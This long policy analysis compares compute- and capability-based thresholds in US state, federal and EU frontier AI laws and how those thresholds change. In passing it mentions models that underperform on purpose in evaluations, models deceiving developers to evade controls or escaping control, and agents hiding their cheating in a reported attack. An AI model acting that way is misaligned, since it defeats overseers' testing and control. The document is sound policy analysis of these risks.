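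The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. A start-up that distilled OpenAI's model for $6 million would therefore have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause was aimed at the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, in which a company trains a huge model, keeps it private and releases only a small copy.

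Large developers could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Deployment included using the model inside the company. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry and brought the law closer to California's. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

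The amendment introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) repealed and replaced the first text, dropping the cost and distillation clauses. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training, and a large developer as one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It does not forbid deployment at unreasonable risk. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

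Under the text, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The clause resembles a ban, but it gives officials no power to refuse a statement, which lists names, addresses, owners and contact details. A developer that ignores the requirement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Large developers must publish a framework that defines the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't follow it. A promise not to release a model above some capability level is therefore enforceable, but the company chooses the level, and a company that makes stricter promises runs a greater risk of being penalized.

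Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about a model and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The main penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would apparently face no fine under it.

The definition of an incident is narrower as well. The 2025 text included a model acting on its own, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't appear to have hurt anyone, so a lawyer would have to argue that the agents' attempts to hide their cheating met the deception criterion.

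Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Less obviously, a company that retrains someone else's model is not one either, unless it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. A large downloaded model stays above that threshold because the count includes the original training run, but the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself uses or intends to use.

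### Illinois and the shared definition

Governor J. B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The definitions in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match those in New York's amended law almost word for word. The maximum penalties are the same and the disclosure statement is similar, but developers renew it every year instead of every two.

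Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, but cannot forbid a model. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

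The engrossed text also gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so an Illinois city probably couldn't copy Bloomington's ban on superintelligence, at least for models above the threshold.

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because the largest developers operate everywhere. A bipartisan House draft uses the same definition. The table compares the criteria in each text.

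| Text | Compute | Other criteria | Who has the full duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | Over 10^26 | Or similar expected performance | Developers without an exemption | Replaced |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Over 10^26 | Or enough compute to match a 2024 model above 10^26 | Developers without an exemption | Replaced |
| SB 1047, final | Over 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning on a covered model | And cost over $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | All developers of covered models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
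| SB 53 | Over 10^26, including later training | Foundation models only | Developers with revenue of about $500 million or more | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 | And cost over $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26, including later training | Foundation models only | Developers with revenue over $500 million | In force from January 2027 |
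| SB 315 | Over 10^26, including later training | Foundation models only | Developers with revenue over $500 million | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

### Four invented models

Suppose that developers build four general-purpose models in 2026, at Heim and Koessler's prices:

- **Large.** A company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, for $210 million.
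- **Distilled.** The same company uses that model to train a small one with nearly the same abilities, with 8 × 10^24 operations, for $5.6 million.
- **Fine-tuned.** A company with $80 million in revenue downloads another developer's model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations, and adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning for $28 million.
- **Efficient.** A company with $1 billion in revenue trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, for about $67 million. It outperforms every model of 2024.

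The table shows whether the company that made each model would have duties because of it.

| Model | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, final | RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | The three current laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes, unless exempt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled | Yes, unless exempt or a derivative | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned | Mostly no, as a derivative | Yes, if reinforcement learning counts as fine-tuning | No | No |
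| Efficient | Yes, unless exempt | No | No | No |

The large model is easy, because it is above every threshold by a wide margin.

The distilled model performs like its teacher, so the February text covers it. But that text exempted derivatives from the main duties, and the only models it excluded from that term were those "entirely independently trained", so the company could argue that its small model was a derivative. The May wording would have been harder to apply, because it depended on what performance one could expect from 8 × 10^24 operations. That is more than enough to match the 2024 benchmark if methods improve sixfold a year, but not quite enough if they improve threefold. The final SB 1047 doesn't cover the model, because a newly trained network isn't a copy. Only the RAISE Act as passed explicitly refers to distilled models.

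The current laws still impose duties on the company because of its large model, so a duty to publish a safety framework could indirectly reduce the danger from the small one. If the company had instead distilled a competitor's model and built nothing larger, no current state law would have applied to it.

SB 1047's extra test was meant for cases like the fine-tuned model. The company used 4 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, above the test's limit of 3 × 10^25, and may have changed the model's abilities considerably. Under the current laws, the company isn't a frontier developer because it didn't use 10^26 operations itself. The original developer has duties, but it may know nothing about the new version.

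Only the equivalent-capability clause covers models that reach the same capability with less compute. Its absence is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to turn the current definition into a ban, because the resulting gap grows each year.

The current laws would cover the efficient model later, because they count the compute used in every update. Once updates add a little more than 5 × 10^24 operations, the model becomes a frontier model, and the company, which has $1 billion in revenue, becomes a large frontier developer. The company would then have to publish a framework and file a statement. Under a ban with the same definition, it would have to stop improving the model, but it could use the same compute to train a better one from scratch.

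## Designs that combine the two tests

A law based only on compute misses the efficient model in that example, and a law based only on capability leaves its developer unsure whether the model is covered until it exists. Drafters have therefore tried to use both tests in one law. SB 1047 at first covered models that met either test, but amendments replaced the capability test with a cost condition that models had to meet in addition to the compute threshold. Most other texts use one test to decide which models the other applies to, or to assign the burden of proof.

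| Design | Above the compute line | Below it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Evaluators test the model and decide | Nothing happens |
| Presumption | The law treats the model as risky unless the developer shows otherwise | An official can still designate the model |
| Cap with safe harbours | Forbidden | Heavier liability, unless the developer shows that the system is weak, narrow or passive |
| Comparative test | Restricted, unless the public already has something as good | Nothing happens |
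| Stop order | An official can halt a model after finding a danger | Nothing happens |

Only the cap bans whole classes of model. The other designs lead to duties, licences or orders about a single model, and some of them would not make sense if a legislature attached a ban to them.

### How "or" and "and" change the errors

Suppose 10 of 100 large models are dangerous, and a compute test and a capability test each miss 20 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Used alone, either test flags 8 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so more than half of the prohibited models are harmless.

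Assume the two tests err independently. If the law forbids any model that either test flags, a dangerous model stays legal only when both tests miss it. That happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time, or for 0.4 of the 10 dangerous models on average. A harmless model stays legal only when both tests clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the time, so the law forbids an average of 17.1 of the 90 harmless models. If the law forbids only models that both tests flag, it stops 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the dangerous models and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

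The two tests may also make mistakes on the same models. The table shows the results if half of each test's mistakes are shared with the other test, and if all of them are.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 10 | Harmless models forbidden, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 2 | 9 |
| "Or", independent mistakes | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| "And", independent mistakes | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| "Or", half the mistakes shared | 1 | 13.5 |
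| "And", half the mistakes shared | 3 | 4.5 |
| "Or" or "and", all mistakes shared | 2 | 9 |

If the two tests made all the same mistakes, the second would add expense without changing any result. They probably share only some. The compute test misses small models that developers trained efficiently or distilled from larger ones, while evaluations miss models whose abilities testers elicited poorly or that underperformed on purpose. Both tests miss a model that becomes dangerous after its last check because a customer connects it to new tools. Both also miss a small pathogen-design program if the capability test uses general benchmarks. A harmless but enormous weather model exceeds the compute threshold, though no sensible test of dangerous ability would flag it.

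The choice between "or" and "and" depends on H, the expected harm from a dangerous model, and B, the benefit of a harmless one. If the tests make mistakes independently, "or" stops 3.2 more dangerous models than "and" but forbids 16.2 more harmless ones, so "or" is better when H is more than about five times B. Below that ratio "and" is better. Using one test alone is never the best of the three options. Supporters of a ban think H is vastly more than five times B, so they should prefer "or". The required ratio rises when dangerous models are rarer. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, H would have to be about 56 times B for "or" to be better.

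The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how many models need testing and when the prohibition can take effect. Under "and", evaluators need to test only the 17 models that exceed the compute threshold, whereas under "or" they have to test the other 83. Only "or" lets the compute threshold stop a training run before it starts, so capability is disputed only for models below the threshold.

### Compute as a filter

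Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a filter. This is an "and" design, because a model has to exceed the compute threshold and then show a worrying ability. They put compute first because a filter needs a measure that is easy to take early in a model's life, which rules out evaluations, risk estimates and the number of users. They want the filter to show regulators which models might be dangerous and to make companies spend enough on understanding those models.

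In the invented example, the filter misses 3.6 dangerous models. Two never reach the evaluators because they fall below the compute threshold, and the evaluators miss 1.6 of the other eight. Lowering the threshold would reduce the first group. If a lower threshold misses only 5 per cent of the dangerous models but catches 40 per cent of the harmless ones, evaluators have to test about 45 models instead of 17. The law then misses 2.4 dangerous models and forbids 3.6 harmless ones, far fewer harmless models than either test would forbid alone.

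A compute threshold that only selects models for testing should therefore be low, while one that is enough on its own to prohibit training has to be much higher. A single number would be wrong for at least one of these purposes.

Koessler and colleagues add a third layer to decide which abilities count as worrying. They suggest starting from the amount of risk that society will accept and working backwards to a level of ability. In a hypothetical case, officials will tolerate an extra one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a novice makes and releases a dangerous virus. They believe that ten novices try every year and that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. Doubling each novice's chance would add about one in a thousand to the yearly risk, so that is the capability threshold.

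If 100 novices try, the same limit allows an increase of only 10 per cent. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had little chance of detecting even a doubling, so no affordable experiment would show whether a model had exceeded that limit. The method gives a reason for the threshold, but the reason depends on a guess about how many people want to make a virus.

A filter could work for a ban on releasing or using a model, but not for a ban on training, because a developer above the compute threshold would learn whether the model was legal only after training it and going through disputes over elicitation, sample sizes and burden of proof. Developers below the threshold, who are nearly all developers, would have the same certainty as under a compute rule. That is a substantial benefit, but it doesn't help with the few companies that supporters of a ban are worried about.

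### The European presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The burden is then on the provider, which can argue under Article 52, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. Providers of models with this classification have additional duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

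The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. *Legal Considerations* therefore describes the threshold as sufficient but not necessary. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this decision, including the number of weights, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The criterion on evaluations also mentions the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Few AI laws mention autonomy in their thresholds, although a law for tool AI would depend on it. A provider can ask for a reassessment of its designation after six months if it has new reasons.

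The number of mistakes under this design depends on how the Commission uses it. If the Commission designated every dangerous model below the line and exempted none above it, the Act would work like "or". If it accepted every good argument for exempting a model above the line and designated none below, the Act would work like "and". If it neither designated models below the line nor exempted any above it, the Act would work like a plain compute threshold.

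The definition would matter much more in a ban. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a ban on such models worked, the most advanced models left would be legal ones trained just below the limit. Read literally, the definition would cover them too, because the best model always matches itself. If the ban failed and someone built a much stronger model, the standard would rise and some forbidden models would become legal. A drafter would have to compare models with those of a fixed date, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 did.

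Developers would also find it harder to contest the presumption, because they would have to show before training that their models would lack high-impact capabilities. Developers forecast general performance fairly well, so one with inefficient methods might succeed by showing that its model would be mediocre. A frontier developer couldn't, so the presumption would cap its training compute.

Designating models below the compute threshold would raise a problem of fair notice. A company might legally train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and find a month later that the Commission had made the model illegal. A criminal ban would therefore have to start from the date of the decision, which would make it an order to stop using one named model. Article 93 of the Act already provides a milder version by letting the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

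### A cap with liability below it

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* applies the two tests separately. It sets hard limits of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s, which a developer cannot avoid by showing that its system is harmless. Capability matters only below these limits, where it determines how much the developer must pay if something goes wrong.

Under Aguirre's proposal, liability for highly autonomous, general and capable systems would not require proof of fault and would also be joint and several. A victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, which would then have to divide it among themselves. This partly addresses the problem of a customer turning an oracle into an agent. If both companies count as responsible, the developer can't avoid paying by blaming the customer who wrote the loop. In some cases Aguirre would add personal criminal liability.

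Developers could return to ordinary liability by making a safety case for one of the safe harbours, including one for low-compute systems. That safe harbour uses compute as evidence of safety, a purpose it suits better than showing danger. Once governments have detailed regulations, following them would become the safe harbour.

These disputes resemble the ones that would arise if the EU presumption triggered a ban, but a mistake has milder consequences. A developer that fails to prove that its system is passive pays more after an accident, whereas under a ban it would lose the product. Companies routinely deal with uncertain liability. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would know that the run was legal, though it might not know which liability rules would apply to the resulting system.

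The ban keeps all the certainty of a compute threshold. MIRI's draft agreement is less certain, because officials can exempt individual runs above the cap and applicants will argue about who deserves an exemption. Aguirre's cap has a different weakness, because liability doesn't forbid anything. A company could build a dangerous model efficiently with 10^26 FLOP and accept the risk of being sued. Only an injunction, a court order to halt training or use, could stop it in time. Aguirre wants the law to set out conditions for one, but "public danger" is open to interpretation, and somebody would have to notice the model first.

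A filter below the cap would narrow this gap. Developers could train freely below 10^25 FLOP. Between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, they could train a model but would need a favourable evaluation before using it. Above 10^27 FLOP, they could not train at all. Aguirre's reporting duty, which starts at 10^25 FLOP, and his proposed tiered licences come close to this design. The disputes would be confined to the middle zone, which a legislature could widen or narrow by moving either threshold.

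### Comparing a model with what is already public

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted weights that the developer had published and the weights of closed models less powerful than the most powerful open one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

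The exemption makes sense for exports, because stopping a company from sending a model abroad achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. It also corrects the compute threshold automatically, though only by loosening it, since more closed models become exempt as open models improve.

But a model's legal status can then change because of other people's work. Suppose a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations scores 58 on some agreed index and the best open model scores 60. The closed model needs no licence. Its developer then improves it to 61, and it needs one. A month later somebody publishes an open model that scores 65, and the closed model no longer needs a licence. The parties also have to agree on what "powerful" means. If it means training compute, the inspector needs a figure for an open model whose developer may never have published one. If it means ability, every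 comparison reopens the arguments about harnesses and benchmarks.

The test would undermine a ban, because the first company to publish a dangerous model would make equally dangerous ones legal for everybody else. A company that wanted to sell a forbidden model could publish a slightly better one, or wait for a competitor to do so. A ban has to compare models with something fixed, such as the tools available in 2021 (OpenAI's baseline for biology), or with sources that aren't AI models.

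### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed federal text that combines the two tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The Act mostly sorts companies by compute and money, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that it sets obligations according to what a system can do. The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training, as the state laws do.

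Heavier duties start for a developer that, over the past three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The heaviest duties start at $5 billion taken in and $10 billion spent. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin as saying that tying coverage to research spending spares smaller innovators. Developers in the top group must hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, which is a very open-ended standard.

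Capability matters directly in the emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk has to be a foreseeable and material one that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

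- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or a user.

This power was new in July. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a discussion draft published in June that relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto.

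The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence, and it lapses after at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary must make a new finding to renew it. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. If the bill had been law and the secretary had judged the risk catastrophic, a provisional order served that day could have lasted until 21 September. If OpenAI had not asked for a hearing, the secretary could have issued a final order on 1 September, when the company confirmed its finding, and that order would have run until 30 November.

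Disputed test results are much easier to use here than in a criminal trial, because at a hearing the secretary has to show only "adequate evidence". A judge can cancel a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, and in practice would ask whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose a month and a half of business before it saw a judge. If the department has published methods for assessing the danger, the secretary must apply them before making a finding, which would make an open standard more like a rule. An order would tell the company exactly what it had to stop. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience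 would be a crime.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so "imminent" describes the risk rather than the timing of the catastrophe. Read literally, the definition covers a model that creates a foreseeable and material risk today, even if the disaster is ten years away. A judge might well insist that "imminent" means something more. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, seems to read it more narrowly, because it supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before "a catastrophe is imminent".

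The bill excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A competitor's chatbot therefore doesn't count as a source, which avoids the flaw in the comparative test. But the weapons item covers only help that "is not publicly available", with no exception for help from foundation models, so a company could argue that help from an open model is publicly available and therefore not covered.

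For tool AI, the most useful feature is that an order can apply to particular uses, users or safeguards. The secretary could prohibit using a model to take actions without human approval but still allow people to use it to answer questions. Such an order would regulate autonomy where it arises, in how people use the model, which neither a compute threshold nor a benchmark does.

An order would also cover models the developer made by modifying the named model, and later models trained substantially on the named model's outputs. This closes part of the distillation gap, since a small copy could fall under the order even if its own training took far less than 10^26 operations. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so it wouldn't reach an outsider who distilled the model independently.

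Because the bill requires a model to meet both tests, no order can start with a model below the compute threshold, however dangerous it is. This would exclude the efficient model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a small program that designs pathogens. The bill suits a halt in response to one known danger, but using it to ban a class of systems would require a new finding for every model every 90 days.

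### Anthropic's narrower draft

In October Anthropic proposed its own bill to lawmakers. The draft is private, so Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the bill's scope from a framework Anthropic published in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the framework covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

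This test requires both compute and size, which excludes small companies. Developers can meet the size requirement through either revenue or spending, so a rich laboratory with no customers can qualify. The efficient model would be covered if its developer earned at least half of its $1 billion from AI.

GPT-4 probably crossed 10^25 in 2023, so a threshold there would include models that nobody now considers dangerous. This is a weak objection to a duty on a few very large companies, but a much stronger one to the House superintelligence bill, which would use the same number to halt any company's work on new models. The lower threshold would stay useful for longer than 10^26, because the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve. The difference would be about 25 months if methods improve threefold a year, or 15 months if they improve sixfold, which is the time that compute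 would take to fall tenfold.

Anthropic's proposed bill would give the government a narrower power to block models than the FRONTIER Act would. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill apparently wouldn't cover a model that helped someone make nerve gas, but the FRONTIER Act would.

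The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model's use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and a judge reviews the decision later. Requiring a judge's approval first protects a company from a hasty or political order, but the model stays in use while experts argue the case. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Any company that writes such a bill will also have to obey it, so lawmakers have reason to ask who benefits from each limit.

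Both texts would stop other parts of the federal government from suspending a model on these grounds. The industry has in mind a recent case in which Anthropic had to cut off access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. A single procedure with published criteria would be fairer than that, but if the commerce secretary didn't want to act, nobody else in the administration could.

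### Where the federal bills stand

In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December on a bill that combined it with other AI measures. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows only that the Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Anthropic's draft has no bill number, and Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted a third text, on catastrophic risk, with Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

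Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the Democratic majorities that take over in January, and may go ahead without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement. That would add a trigger based on how a company develops its models, which neither compute nor a test of the finished model measures.

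The rewrite would also override only state laws that are less strict than the bill. By contrast, the July text bars states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Neither version lists bans among the subjects on which it overrides state law, so a state might still be able to forbid training above a compute cap. But a separate part of Obernolte and Trahan's original package would suspend for three years any state law on how developers build AI models, including a compute cap.

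## Changing the line after the law is passed

A legislature that writes a compute threshold into a statute also has to decide who may change it, because better methods and larger training runs will soon make the number wrong. Whether the threshold should be raised or lowered depends on what the law uses it for.

A cap should keep certain abilities out of reach, so it has to fall as better methods let developers achieve those abilities with smaller training runs. A reporting threshold should pick out the few most advanced models, so it has to rise as the largest runs grow. Suppose both start at 10^26 FLOP in 2024. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the cap should be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by 2026. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, the reporting threshold should by then be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 144 times the cap.

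A ban needs its own compute threshold and its own procedure for changing it, rather than a definition of "frontier model" borrowed from an existing reporting law. If the ban borrowed that definition, an agency that later raised the reporting threshold to spare small companies some paperwork would also legalise larger training runs.

The power to change a cap makes it less predictable. Developers, inspectors and judges can all look up the current figure, but companies order chips and build data centres years ahead. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP under a cap of 10^27 can't know what the cap will be when the chips arrive. The law could apply the cap in force when training began, but developers would then rush to start large runs before each cut. Officials would also face lobbying and lawsuits over every revision, since each one reopens the question of how much compute is dangerous.

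### Who may change the number

| Text | Who decides | What they can change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Anything | 10^26 stays |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | A state agency, with a board's approval | The two compute figures | 10^26 stays |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The thresholds, plus extra benchmarks and indicators | 10^25 stays |
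| S. 2938 (bill) | Congress and the president, on the energy secretary's proposal | The whole definition | 10^26 stays until the programme expires |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China | The FLOP thresholds | 10^24 stays |

Under California's SB 53, the legislature must adopt any change to the law's definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Earlier drafts let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology instead recommends each year whether and how to update the definitions. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's official register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the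 Business and Professions Code*, listed none in August 2026.

A threshold set by statute is harder to challenge in court than one set by regulation, but also harder to amend. Slow amendment does little damage to a disclosure law, but under a cap, each year of delay would let developers build models that the legislature had meant to forbid.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have given an agency more power by requiring the Government Operations Agency to reset the main threshold and the fine-tuning threshold every year from 2027. The agency would have had to consider similar federal thresholds, the views of interested groups, and the compute used to train any covered models that officials had identified as likely to cause critical harm. That list left out dangerous models too small to be covered,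 which would have been the best evidence for lowering the thresholds, but the agency could have considered them under a general instruction to follow the scientific literature.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. One seat was for the AI industry and another for the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. Whoever appointed a member could dismiss them, so a governor who disliked a proposed threshold could have replaced several of the members voting on it.

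In the European Union, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without passing a new one. The Parliament or the Council can block it by objecting within three months, which either can extend to six. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to act when necessary for the thresholds to "reflect the state of the art", and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as possible reasons. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it brings more models over it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let models below it have dangerous abilities. Following the state of the art suits the Act's duties, but under a ban it would require the Commission to permit whatever the leading companies had recently built.

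The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power or published a proposal to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing the threshold between reviews.

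An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the line within months. In September the threshold in the EU AI Act was still 10^25, even though a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, had taken effect in July.

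Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) lets the secretary of energy propose a change to which AI systems it covers, but Congress must approve it. The bill initially covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must take part in a federal testing programme, and the bill forbids anyone who doesn't comply to release such a system, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. The secretary may propose an entirely new definition, which could be based on capability instead of compute. It takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law, which requires a vote of both chambers and either the president's approval or a veto override. The bill provides no fast track for the vote, so a change would be about as hard to pass as a new statute.

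MIRI's agreement would be much quicker to amend. Scher and colleagues give control to an Executive Council that starts with only two members, the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. Other powerful states could join the council later, but each new member with a veto would slow down amendments. Coalition countries outside the council would have to enforce thresholds they had no vote on.

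American courts might not enforce those numbers automatically either. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not law it could enforce. Congress had dealt with part of this problem in the Clean Air Act by telling the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its phase-out of harmful chemicals if the treaty's schedule became faster. A law implementing MIRI's agreement would need a similar instruction.

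### What American courts let an agency change

Federal courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and follow the agency's reading only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* shows the difference with a dispute about electric motors. A federal law regulated "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided the term included motors up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the law unclear and deferred to the department. Today a court would be more likely to compare the two definitions itself and choose the better one.

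A law that banned "frontier models" without saying who defines them would invite lawsuits when an agency changed the threshold. If the agency lowered it from 10^26 operations to 10^25, for example, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 would argue that its model was well below the frontier.

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law that tells an agency to define and update the "technical conditions" for frontier models. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, until someone invents a kind of AI that needs little compute to become highly capable. If the agency then added a capability test, a sceptical court might rule that Congress had never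 clearly authorised it. The problem would probably be more serious for a ban than for a licensing requirement, because a ban could close an entire line of business.

Congress can largely avoid both problems by delegating explicitly. The statute could name the agency, tell it to reset the cap every year, and state the purpose, such as continuing to forbid the level of ability that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have produced in 2026. If Congress also wants the agency to add capability tests or change how inspectors count compute, the statute should say so. An agency that may change only the cap couldn't respond to an invention that made the cap irrelevant.

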